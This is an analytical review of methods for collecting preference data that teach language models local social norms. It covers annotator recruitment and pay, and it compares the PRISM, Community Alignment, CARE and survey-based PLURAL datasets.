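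Platform workers also differ from the people around them. All the Toloka workers in this survey used their own computers and knew English, and the researchers judged most of them to be middle class. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60 percent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, which makes most annotation tasks unusable for them. Older villagers who know local customs well, such as how many times a guest should decline food, are unlikely to be among the workers. The review suggests adapting tools to contributors, as some projects have done by letting farmers who cannot read give their labels aloud.

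Recruiting annotators from different sources also makes cultures harder to compare. All three Americans in Havaldar and colleagues' study were volunteers at the researchers' university, while all the Dutch, Mexican, Japanese and Nigerian annotators came from Prolific. Differences between the American and Nigerian answers may therefore partly reflect differences between campus volunteers and paid website users. Some of the Chinese and Korean annotators were volunteers at the same American university, and living abroad could have changed what seems appropriate to them. The Arabic project's ten-year residence rule reduces this risk, but the ten years need not be recent.

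### Why one annotator is not enough

When a single annotator calls a reply rude, the developer cannot know whether most people in that culture would agree. In the study of taarof, native Persian speakers departed from the expected response in nearly one scene in five. If each annotator departs from the norm at random one time in five, a majority of three independent annotators will be wrong only about one time in ten, but each judgement will cost three times as much.

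That calculation treats every departure as a mistake. If a fifth of the population follows a different custom, a larger panel will measure the split more accurately, but majority voting won't remove it. An estimate of an 80 percent share would typically be off by about 23 percentage points with three annotators and 13 points with ten. Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts, enough to detect a clear division but not a subtle one.

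When a panel is small, one annotator's choice can change which replies count as acceptable. Havaldar and colleagues numbered the five replies along a scale, for example from proud to humble. They took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the annotators' choices, rounded $\mu-0.674\sigma$ and $\mu+0.674\sigma$, and accepted every reply in that range. If three annotators from a country choose replies 1, 2 and 3, the range before rounding is 1.33 to 2.67, so all three replies count as acceptable. If the third annotator chooses reply 2 instead, the range is 1.28 to 2.06, and reply 3 counts as an error.

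Adding three human judgements to each of the 35,100 pairs in the larger Arabic dataset would cost about $31,000 at Havaldar and colleagues' rate of $0.29 per choice. Ten judgements per pair would cost about $102,000, as much as the dialogues.

Annotators also disagree more in some places than in others, so a fixed number per item will be too many in some places and too few in others. Koch and colleagues had three annotators label every comment. Krippendorff's alpha for whether a comment referred to gender was 0.80 in India, 0.79 in Kenya and 0.54 in Nigeria. Annotators then labelled each reference as positive, negative or neutral. In Nigeria, all three chose different labels for 306 comments, or 19 percent of those that referred to gender, compared with 14 comments in India. One comment that divided annotators was "man must hustle", which can be read as a plain remark or as a rule about what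 men owe their families.

The researchers treat such splits as evidence of real ambiguity instead of discarding them as mistakes, but some may have occurred because annotators did not know the language. The three Nigerian annotators reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba, but about 7 percent of the Nigerian comments contained Igbo, and annotators had instructions to use a translation tool for language they did not understand. This cannot be the whole explanation, since 11 percent of the Indian comments contained Tamil, which was not among that team's main languages either, and the Indian annotators agreed well. With three people per country, one unusual annotator could also account for much of the difference. A developer who kept only the majority label could not investigate these explanations, so it is worth recording who gave which answer, as Koch and colleagues did.

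### How pay and rejection change the answers

On many crowdwork platforms, the person who posts a task can refuse to pay for work they consider poor. Munir and colleagues report that workers in poorer countries respond by guessing what the requester wants and suppressing their own cultural judgement. This damages data on norms more than carelessness does, because careless errors partly cancel out, while workers who all guess at an American requester's taste err in the same direction. Their answers will then tend to match, so high agreement could be a sign of bad data.

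Suppose an annotator in Amman sees two replies to an invitation, one that accepts at once and one that politely declines first. She would decline first herself, but the task is in English, the company is foreign and her last batch was returned without pay. If she picks the direct reply, a model trained on her choice will learn the opposite of what she knows, and nothing in the preference record will show this. The review only briefly summarises evidence from many kinds of annotation, so how often this happens with social norms is unknown.

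Common quality checks can make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues used a training phase, attention tests and human audits of annotators' written explanations. Such tests catch people who click at random, but if the "correct" answer to a test question is itself a matter of custom, annotators with different customs can fail too. Winata and colleagues avoided this by randomly deleting a few words from 5 percent of the translations and expecting checkers to notice and repair the gaps. Checkers didn't have to agree with the researchers about customs to pass.

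Paying by the item rewards speed, which favours generic answers over local ones. Munir and colleagues cite studies in which volunteers were often more accurate than paid workers on specialised material, and people with direct experience of a subject did better than ordinary crowdworkers. This may not mean that developers can rely on unpaid work, because volunteers choose topics and hours that suit them, and few people would revise 134 dialogues about agriculture and funerals without pay.

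Crowdworkers also report benefits from the work. In Williams and colleagues' survey, 73 percent agreed that it had helped them become financially independent, and many said their families respected it. The respondents had stayed on the platform and chosen to answer a survey there, so the figure probably overstates how content crowdworkers are. Several wanted to talk to other workers to clarify instructions, and one reported never getting a reply from requesters to suggestions or observations. Ignoring such messages is bad management in most labelling tasks, but it matters more when the task is to record a local norm, because an ignored message may explain that neither of the two replies on offer is something a person there would say.

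## Preference rankings collected from people in several countries

A preference ranking conveys a social norm only if the replies being ranked differ on that norm, so its value depends on where the replies came from as well as on who ranked them. Researchers have built two large sets of rankings with people from several countries, PRISM and Community Alignment. A smaller set, CARE, focuses specifically on culture.

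To collect a ranking, either the annotator or the researchers write a prompt, and one or more language models write candidate responses, usually two to four. The annotator picks the best response or scores each one, and may explain the choice. One prompt in the survey that preceded Community Alignment was "Help me talk to my mom." An annotator who picks a reply that recommends patience over one that recommends frankness may think people should be patient with their mothers, or may just like the kinder wording, and a developer needs the explanation to tell which.

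### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

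The participant wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models answered it, each instructed to use no more than 50 words. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, now giving two answers per turn. At the end, the participant wrote a few sentences on what had been good, bad or missing.

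Scores contain more information than choices. Someone who scores two answers 90 and 20 has a much stronger preference than someone who scores them 52 and 50, but both produce the same record for DPO. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, point out that standard DPO treats all choices as equally strong, which can let many weak preferences outweigh a few strong ones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 90.

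The participants disagreed a lot. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of getting the top score when it was among the candidates. Popularity also varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, because the order of the leading models also changed across random samples of 100 participants.

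PRISM covers many countries but has few participants in most of them. The researchers wanted samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, which required at least 300 people in each country, together about 40 percent of all participants. They recruited the rest through separate studies in 33 other countries, with an average of fewer than 30 people per country. All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and Zhang and colleagues found that 99 percent of the comparisons are in English. The data therefore contain very few examples of Spanish speakers choosing between formal and informal "you".

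The instructions also steered participants towards subjects such as abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Choices between answers on these subjects can reveal a person's values, but they provide little information about how people in a given place turn down an invitation.

### What people chose and what models wrote

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether models' default answers vary enough for people to express their preferences. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or a wedding toast, in a local language (half of the Indian participants used English).

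Every prompt had four answers. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three by hand: two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one that was balanced. For 70 percent of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey.

- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and deference to authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual autonomy.
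- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise tolerance, diversity and a say in public decisions.

A secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each participant's score on a dimension was the average value of the answers they chose. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. On the hand-picked answers, this judge agreed with the researchers' labels 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

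In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

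The 41 percent figure excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, so it does not mean that the other 59 percent of people dislike what models write. The researchers left those choices out because the default answer usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, and including it would have given that side two of the four options. Participants chose the default answer often, from 35 percent of the time in India to 61 percent in the United States. With those choices included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

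People's scores are much noisier than the models' scores. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or about seven on each if the split was even. Without the default answers, an American's score on a dimension would be based on about three choices, and three random picks can easily produce an extreme average. A model's score is an average over all the prompts. Some of the apparent variety among people is therefore due to chance, but chance cannot explain why nearly all the models lean the same way. The models are from the same generation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and those in use in 2026 may behave differently.

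The most important result for local norms may be that people's preferences varied widely within each country, with much the same spread in all five. A social norm should produce the opposite pattern, with broad agreement inside a country and differences between countries. The researchers chose answers that differed in values, used everyday prompts and did not translate some prompts that made little sense elsewhere, so the result doesn't mean that Indians and Italians have the same norms. But it does suggest that a model could learn nearly the same thing from two countries' rankings of such answers.

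### Choosing from four similar answers

Annotators can't choose a view that none of the candidate responses expresses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. If all four candidates are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the least bad, perhaps the warmest. The dataset then records her choosing a secular reply and lacks her real preference.

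Developers usually obtain candidate responses by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The responses differ in wording but often have the same content. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of its replies began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Raising the temperature did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

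In negatively correlated sampling, generating one kind of candidate response makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". With this prompt, one of GPT-4o's replies about procrastination praised slowing down to enjoy a conversation, while another suggested spending just five minutes on the task. The table gives the average results for the 60 everyday prompts as counts per 1,000.

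| Per 1,000 prompts | Separate sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Sets with at least one traditional response | 150 | 600 |
| Sets with no traditional response | 850 | 400 |
| Sets with at least one survival response | 300 | 530 |
| Sets with no survival response | 700 | 470 |

With separate sampling, an annotator who always prefers a traditional response could choose one for only 150 of the 1,000 prompts. Her other 850 choices would depend on other qualities, such as length or tone.

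Showing people more candidates would be an inefficient solution. If every response has the same chance $p$ of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of four is

$$1-(1-p)^4=0.15,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx0.04$$

To reach 60 percent at that rate, an annotator would have to read about 23 responses per prompt. The number would be higher if, as is likely, some prompts almost never produce a traditional response.

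Some of the 400 sets that still lack a traditional response may belong to prompts that leave little room for one, such as "Who were the Normans?" A bigger limitation for local norms is that the sets can include only responses the model is able to generate. If a developer gave the model the Iranian taxi driver's "Be my guest this time" and asked for responses with diverse values, it might write a grateful reply, a thrifty one, a pious one and a cheerful one, all accepting the free ride.

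### Whether models learn from the more varied sets

Zhang and colleagues then tested how the choice of candidate answers affects training. They used the opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three sets of candidates: separate samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B. A GPT-4o judge simulated an annotator who always prefers one value, such as tradition. After training, the same judge compared the new model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50 percent means training made no difference.

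The table shows the win rates for Llama 3.3 70B after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

| Value to learn | One model, separate samples | 21 models (original PRISM answers) | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

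Using 21 models barely helped because they mostly leaned the same way. The researchers report that win rates rose from close to chance to around 70 to 90 percent across their fine-tuning methods. This fairly summarizes the results for three of the four values, but secular-rational win rates reached only 55 to 70 percent. The starting model already gave secular answers, so it had less room to move. By the same reasoning, self-expression should also have gained little, but it gained a lot.

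More forceful training with reinforcement learning did not make up for poor candidate answers. When the researchers used it with the separately sampled sets to push models towards traditional or survival values, the models tended to end up refusing to answer. Some models trained on the original PRISM answers replied "no" to almost everything until the researchers constrained them to stay closer to the starting model.

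Zhang and colleagues used one judge both to label the training data and to score the results. This would be a serious flaw if they were trying to show that people prefer the trained models, but they argue that they were testing only whether a model can learn a given judge's preferences from a given set of candidates. Even a judge with odd ideas about tradition has consistent preferences that training could pick up, but with separate sampling, training mostly failed to do so.

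This defence is sound for the comparison between the three sets, but it doesn't show whether people with traditional values would like the trained model's answers. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge matched their labels 85.8 percent of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78.3 percent for survival versus self-expression. A model could win by learning whatever GPT-4o associates with tradition, such as mentions of faith and family. The researchers tested only these two dimensions, so they consider their evidence that ordinary sampling fails stronger than their evidence that negatively correlated sampling works.

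### Community Alignment

The resulting dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, more than eight times as many as PRISM, by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66 percent of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. The annotators worked in two rounds in 2025, and the second round recruited more people from groups that were scarce in the first.

Annotators chose one of four responses to each prompt. The researchers supplied some of the prompts, and the annotators wrote the others. Each conversation ran for two to four turns. In the first turn, three responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default answer. In later turns, all four came from negatively correlated sampling. To keep the responses from reading like position statements, the researchers instructed the model not to begin with phrases that announce a point of view.

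Annotators were instructed to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. This is a sensible precaution against workers guessing what a foreign requester wants, but it also means the data records personal taste. Under these instructions, a Brazilian annotator who prefers a blunt reply should choose it even if she knows most Brazilians would find it rude.

Annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons. One preferred a response about a child because it recognised that children develop at their own pace. A developer can learn from such a comment that the content mattered and not just the length. But annotators had to write in English so that managers could check the explanations, and a Hindi speaker may have no English word for the kind of disrespect she noticed.

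Annotators also needed English to follow the instructions, which affected who could take part. Of the Indian annotators, 82 percent had at least a degree, 74 percent were under 35 and 69 percent were men. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match target figures for each country, but they could not balance education and warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

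An average over all annotators can hide how well a model serves smaller groups. Imai and colleagues trained a small Llama model with DPO separately on PRISM and Community Alignment, then measured how much more probability it gave to the responses people preferred than to those they rejected. With both datasets, the gap tended to be smaller for education groups with few annotators. The overall average did not show this because the larger groups contributed most of the comparisons.

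Later projects have used the dataset more for its size than for its languages. Imai and colleagues used only the English part. *PALMs* (2026) trained a separate model for each country, but first machine-translated the other languages into English so that differences between countries would not reflect differences between languages. Translation makes the comparison cleaner, but it can erase norms that a language expresses through its grammar, such as the Hindi pronoun a speaker uses for an elder. *PLURAL* (2026), which compares the dataset with one made from value surveys, kept only the prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

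### CARE and questions about culture

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) instead selected the questions in *CARE* for their cultural content. They went through existing datasets by hand and removed general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has. From Aya, which volunteers wrote, they kept 27 percent of the Chinese samples, 18 percent of the Japanese and 3 percent of the Arabic. Sahu and colleagues, who labelled the whole of Aya automatically, classed 68 percent of it as cultural, so such figures depend heavily on what one counts as cultural.

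Few of the remaining questions concerned social norms or everyday habits, so native speakers who were studying abroad wrote 646 new ones. They looked for ideas by searching social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad". This is a clever way to find norms that people at home leave unspoken, but it favours norms that surprise foreigners and could miss those that differ between neighbouring towns or social classes.

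The finished dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and about 31,700 responses. Nine models answered each question, and native speakers ranked the answers by cultural appropriateness and scored them from 1 to 10. Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators did the main annotation. Nine others repeated part of it, and the two groups agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92. This may be partly because annotators were asked what was culturally appropriate rather than which reply they liked. People who prefer different replies can still agree on which one their neighbours would find proper, and that judgement is closer to a social norm.

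The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each question and used DPO to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They held back 150 questions per culture for testing, 30 of them on social norms. The table gives the average scores out of 10 on those norm questions before and after training.

| Model | Chinese norms | Arab norms | Japanese norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.55 → 7.90 | 6.33 → 6.93 | 5.67 → 5.80 |
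| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.48 → 7.66 | 5.44 → 5.55 | 4.13 → 4.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.62 → 5.36 | 2.87 → 3.70 | 2.47 → 2.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.93 → 4.53 | 2.03 → 2.46 | 2.40 → 2.43 |

All 12 scores rose, by about 0.4 points on average. Each score is based on 30 questions, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but all 12 scores are unlikely to have risen by chance. Over all the test questions, Llama's score on Chinese culture rose the most, from 3.78 to 4.88, or 29 percent.

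Guo and colleagues conclude that models that already understand a culture better benefit more from this training, but their results only partly support this. Mistral started low and improved little, but Llama also started well below Gemma and Qwen and gained more than either on all three cultures. Training on questions about both foreign cultures and the local one also helped, raising the average for Arab culture from 2.98 to 3.50 in one experiment. Perhaps models learn from the contrast that the right answer depends on the place.

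The small CARE set beat general preference data in nearly every comparison, although UltraFeedback, a general dataset, did slightly better in one Arabic test. Guo and colleagues say that CARE had 3 to 17 times fewer samples than the general data. This is true for Arabic (644 training questions against about 2,000 general pairs) and Japanese (757 against up to 12,900), but the Chinese sets were similar in size (1,513 questions against at most about 2,000 pairs).

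The reason CARE did better is less clear. Most of the general data was translated from English, covered other subjects and used preferences that did not come from people. CARE differed in all three ways, and its test questions came from the same collection as its training questions. The comparison is good evidence for using relevant data rather than a larger amount of irrelevant data. Measuring how much the native annotators' judgements contributed would require training on the same questions with a language model's rankings in place of theirs.

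### What the rankings cover and omit

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,500 participants | 3,603 annotators | 9 main annotators, 9 checkers |
| Places | 75 countries of birth, weighted to the US and UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Chinese, Arab and Japanese cultures |
| Languages | 99% English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese |
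| Size | 27,172 comparisons | 233,319 comparisons | 3,490 questions, about 31,700 responses |
| What judges expressed | How good each response was | Their own preference | Cultural appropriateness |

Community Alignment includes no country in Africa, the Middle East, East Asia or Southeast Asia. CARE adds three cultures, but it had only two main annotators for the whole Arab world. By comparison, Al Kautsar and colleagues hired two for each of 13 Arab countries. PRISM covers more places, but it has too few people in most of them to distinguish a local norm from a few individuals' tastes.

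New collections tend to add languages, which is not quite the same as adding places. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare language models' answers, mostly in French. Its developers plan to add European languages that are underrepresented in existing datasets, and aim to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each. Questions about who the users are remain an optional future feature. Without them, a model developer could not easily tell whether a vote in French came from Lyon, Dakar or Montreal, where the same refusal may sound quite different.

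Dialects and regional languages are mostly missing too. Community Alignment offered its Indian annotators Hindi or English, so a Tamil speaker could take part only in a second language. CARE treats Arabic as a single language. Because models wrote nearly all the candidate responses, annotators seldom saw responses worded the way people around them talk, and they could not choose wording that none of the candidates used.

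All three datasets record how people judge what a machine wrote to them. They cover conversations between people only when a user asks for help with one, as in the request about talking to a mother. An annotator's choice then shows which advice she prefers, but not what she would say to her mother, how her mother would answer, or at what point one of them would take offence.

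## Preference data generated from value surveys

Community Alignment needed 3,603 annotators to cover five countries. Social scientists have already interviewed many more people, in many more countries, about their values and how they think people should behave. A developer who could turn those interviews into preference data would not have to recruit annotators.

*PLURAL* describes an attempt by researchers at Cornell University to generate preference data from the Integrated Values Survey. This survey combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study and contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Trained interviewers questioned nationally representative samples face to face, usually at least 1,200 people per country. The survey therefore includes people whom annotation platforms mostly miss, such as an Indian man over 60 who had not finished primary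 school.

### From survey answer to preference record

A survey answer contains neither a prompt nor a response, so the researchers used language models to write both. They first had to choose the questions. They recombined questions that interviewers had asked together, such as those about which qualities children should have, into 59 groups. Then they sorted the groups using a distinction from the psychologist Milton Rokeach.

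- Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, for example that children should be obedient.
- Descriptive beliefs concern how the world is, for example whether elections are fair.
- Primitive beliefs are basic convictions about oneself and the world, such as belief in God. The researchers also put personal practices here, such as how often someone attends religious services.

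The researchers wanted only prescriptive beliefs, so two of them labelled every group independently. They agreed on 79.7 percent. The researchers kept the 35 groups that at least one labeller had called prescriptive, added six after a review and dropped the other 18, which left 41.

They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. Simulations showed that 100 people were enough to reproduce that mix closely. But a sample of 100 is small for measuring the values themselves. If half the country holds a view, the estimate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points.

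For each person and each group of questions, one of three language models (GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 or DeepSeek-V3.2) received the person's demographic details, the questions and the answers, and wrote five triplets. Each triplet has a prompt asking for advice, a preferred response that fits the person's answers, and a dispreferred response that goes against them. These responses tended to be terse, so a model then expanded each one without changing its position.

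$$2{,}000\ \text{people}\times41\ \text{groups}\times5\ \text{triplets}=410{,}000$$

The researchers give the size of the dataset as about 500,000 triplets, which is more than this procedure would produce.

The instructions require the two responses in each pair to take opposite sides, so they should differ on a value, whereas freely sampled responses often do not.

### One respondent's view of strikes

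One published triplet comes from a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. The example omits her answer to the survey question on whether she had joined, might join or would never join an unofficial strike, but she presumably chose "would never".

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Survey answer (inferred) | She would never join an unofficial strike |
| Prompt | Coworkers plan an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the user fears losing her job |
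| Preferred response | Do not join; report the dangers through official channels and protect your job and family |
| Dispreferred response | Consider joining; management cannot fire everyone, and the next accident is coming |

The survey answer supports only the decision not to strike. The model added the reasons, including job security, family stability and the stress of confrontation. A woman who refused to strike because she was loyal to her employer would have received much the same text, although she might disagree with most of it. Nothing in the triplet is specific to Brazil either. The preferred response refers to "the position you've shared" when the user has shared none, probably because the second-stage prompt specified which position the model should maintain.

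The social norm would matter most next, when she has to tell her coworkers that she won't join them, but neither response deals with that moment. She might say so openly, give an excuse or avoid the subject, and her coworkers might resent one of these more than the others.

In the triplet for the Indian man over 60, the user is a rice farmer whose family has worked the same village land for generations. The published details place him in a town of 100,000 to 500,000 people and do not mention farming. The village may well reflect the model's stereotype of elderly Indians with little schooling.

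The researchers checked 50 random triplets by hand and judged 98 percent of them faithful to the survey questions and the direction of the answers. Some contained convincing local detail, such as the Japanese concept of *meiwaku* (causing trouble for others), while others contained mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The check shows that the models rarely reversed anyone's opinion, but nobody could ask the respondents whether they recognised the reasoning as their own.

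### Whether the values survive

To test how much information the conversion loses, the researchers tried to predict people's countries from their data. They used 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. A simple classifier identified the correct country for 89.4 percent of people from their raw survey answers. For the generated data, the researchers converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the dispreferred response's numbers from the preferred response's, and averaged the differences for each person. The classifier was right for 78.0 percent of people when it used these averages.

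Most differences between countries therefore seem to remain. However, the models that wrote the triplets were given each respondent's country, so some of the 78 percent may reflect the models' associations with Japan or Zimbabwe rather than the respondents' answers. The subtraction removes these associations only where they appear equally in both responses.

The researchers next tested whether a model could learn from the data. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They compared the models' answers with GLOBE, a study of over 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give bonuses equally or by merit, and GPT-5 Mini rated which way each answer leaned on a scale from 1 to 7. The error is the average distance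 between the model's scores and the country's.

Training reduced the error for all five countries, by between 15.7 percent (Japan) and 27.7 percent (India). These percentages compare each trained model with the untrained one, although the abstract describes the reduction as relative to "strong baselines". Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent.

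Much of the improvement may have little to do with the particular country. The real profiles of the five countries were 0.494 points apart on average, but the five trained models were only 0.089 apart, so they kept about 18 percent of the variation. India's error fell from 1.304 to 0.943. Suppose a model trained on another country's data is 0.089 points from the Indian model. Its error against India can then be at most

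$$0.943+0.089=1.032$$

which is still 21 percent below the untrained model's error. On that assumption, training on the other country's data would have given at least three quarters of the Indian gain. The models may have learned something that all the triplets share, such as taking a firm position. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone kept up to 30 percent of the variation, so DPO seems to be responsible for part of the loss.

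A comparison with invented people gives better evidence that the survey answers matter. The researchers generated another Indian dataset in the same way, but from a language model's invented descriptions of people connected with India. With about 5,000 triplets each, the dataset based on invented people reduced the error by 7.0 percent, and the one based on survey respondents reduced it by 18.1 percent.

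Two of the nine dimensions did not improve on average. Error increased on humane orientation and hardly changed on gender egalitarianism. The researchers suggest that safety training may make models less likely to give the less egalitarian answers that match some countries' profiles. They deliberately kept views such as "bribery can be justified" and "men have more right to jobs than women" in the data, and leave developers to decide what to do with them.

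### What people in three countries thought

The researchers also recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan. Each evaluator saw ten dilemmas, with two responses to each, and chose the response more typical of values commonly held in their country. Evaluators chose the trained model's response over the untrained model's 66 percent of the time. The rate was 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. For a dilemma about a family reunion, the trained model suggested a WhatsApp group, which one evaluator called "quintessentially Indian".

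These percentages probably overstate how often users would notice a difference, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. The evaluators were also less representative than the survey's respondents. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men.

A second group compared the trained model with one trained on Community Alignment, a dataset Zhang and colleagues built by having annotators pick the best of four model-written responses.

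| | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows generated from the survey | 18,096 | 18,157 |
| Training rows from Community Alignment | 53,988 | 32,648 |
| Evaluators' choices for the survey-trained model | 62% | 52% |

Community Alignment also did worse on GLOBE, with a moderate gain for India and none for Brazil. The researchers correctly conclude that PLURAL did not do better because it had more rows. But the row counts overstate Community Alignment's size. If each choice among four responses became three pairs, as is common, the 53,988 Indian rows represent about 18,000 human choices.

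The result does not show that surveys are generally a better source than people's choices. In a GLOBE dilemma, the model must take a side on a question of values, which is what the generated triplets train it to do. Annotators in Community Alignment could choose a response for its tone, length or usefulness, none of which GLOBE measures. Many of their conversations were also in Hindi or Portuguese, while the survey-based triplets and the published test examples are in English. A test on everyday requests in Portuguese might well favour Community Alignment. Even on the dilemmas chosen to show the largest differences, Brazilian evaluators were almost evenly split.

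### Using the questions without the answers

Two other projects generate cultural training data without using anyone's survey answers. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, CultureSPA. The researchers gave 260 World Values Survey questions to Llama 3 8B as examples and had it write 13,000 similar ones. The model answered each question once with no culture named and once as a person from each of 18 countries. When naming the country changed the answer, the researchers kept the question and the changed answer. They then fine-tuned the same model on the resulting 62,127 examples.

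Training raised the average score only slightly, from 66.22 to 67.29, on a scale where 100 means that the model's answers match a country's most common survey answers. A more elaborate prompt, which asked the untrained model to consider how the country's culture relates to others, scored 67.50. Xu and colleagues argue that answers that change with the country are more likely to represent its culture accurately, and keeping those answers did work better than keeping random ones. But stereotypes would also make the answers change with the country. The training can only bring out what the model had already learned about Kenyans or Thais, whether or not it is true.

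Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, have a model write open questions and longer answers, then revise both repeatedly. Their method gives a high score to answers that other cultures would be unlikely to give, and to answers that seem central to the culture. To measure how central an answer is, a language model plays 21 people, including ordinary members of the culture and experts on it. For each of them the method calculates

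$$\Delta_c(y\mid x)=\log p(c\mid x,y)-\log p(c\mid x)$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to culture $c$ after seeing only the question $x$, and $p(c\mid x,y)$ is the probability after it has also seen the answer $y$. If an answer about duty to one's parents raises the probability of China from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is $\log4\approx1.39$.

The formula favours answers that make the culture easy to guess, and stereotyped answers do this very well. Native annotators nevertheless rated the resulting data as more accurate than the comparison datasets. Training on it raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score over several cultural tests from 53.2 to 62.5, but telling the model to play a member of the culture, without this training, raised the score to 59.4. Across three models, the training added 1.0 to 3.1 points to what the instruction achieved.

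Yao and colleagues also tested CultureLLM, a dataset that expands real World Values Survey answers. For Qwen, it did slightly better than their own data on survey and opinion questions, which they attributed to its similarity to those tests. Across all the tests it scored 58.3, below the role-playing instruction, so training on survey answers may mostly teach a small model to answer surveys.

### Why a value does not settle what to say

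The main objection to all this work is that surveys record values, whereas social norms govern what people do in a situation. A model can learn from a survey roughly how many Malaysians think children should be obedient, but not how a grown daughter there should turn down her father's advice or whether she may do it in front of guests.

Surveys also ask people for their own opinions, but a norm depends on what people expect of one another. One evaluator in *PLURAL* wrote that Japanese society strongly values harmony and unity, but that they personally care more about individual expression. A value survey would record the personal preference, but at a meeting in Osaka the same person might well follow the expectation they disagree with. A model that drafts their emails would need to account for that expectation.

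The researchers removed personal practices because these do not indicate what an AI should recommend when values conflict. This is reasonable for a dataset about values, and it probably removed little information about norms. A model cannot learn how to greet a priest from data on how often people attend religious services. The larger problem is that the survey has very few questions about conduct in conversation, so keeping all 59 groups would not have filled this gap.

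Writing everything in English may do more harm. The researchers did so because a model can be fluent in a language and still have foreign values, and using one language separates values from differences in wording. But norms often depend on wording. A triplet in English can teach a model to favour deference, but not which Japanese verb form shows it to a customer. The published test would not detect this failure because it too scores which position the model takes, not how the model words it.

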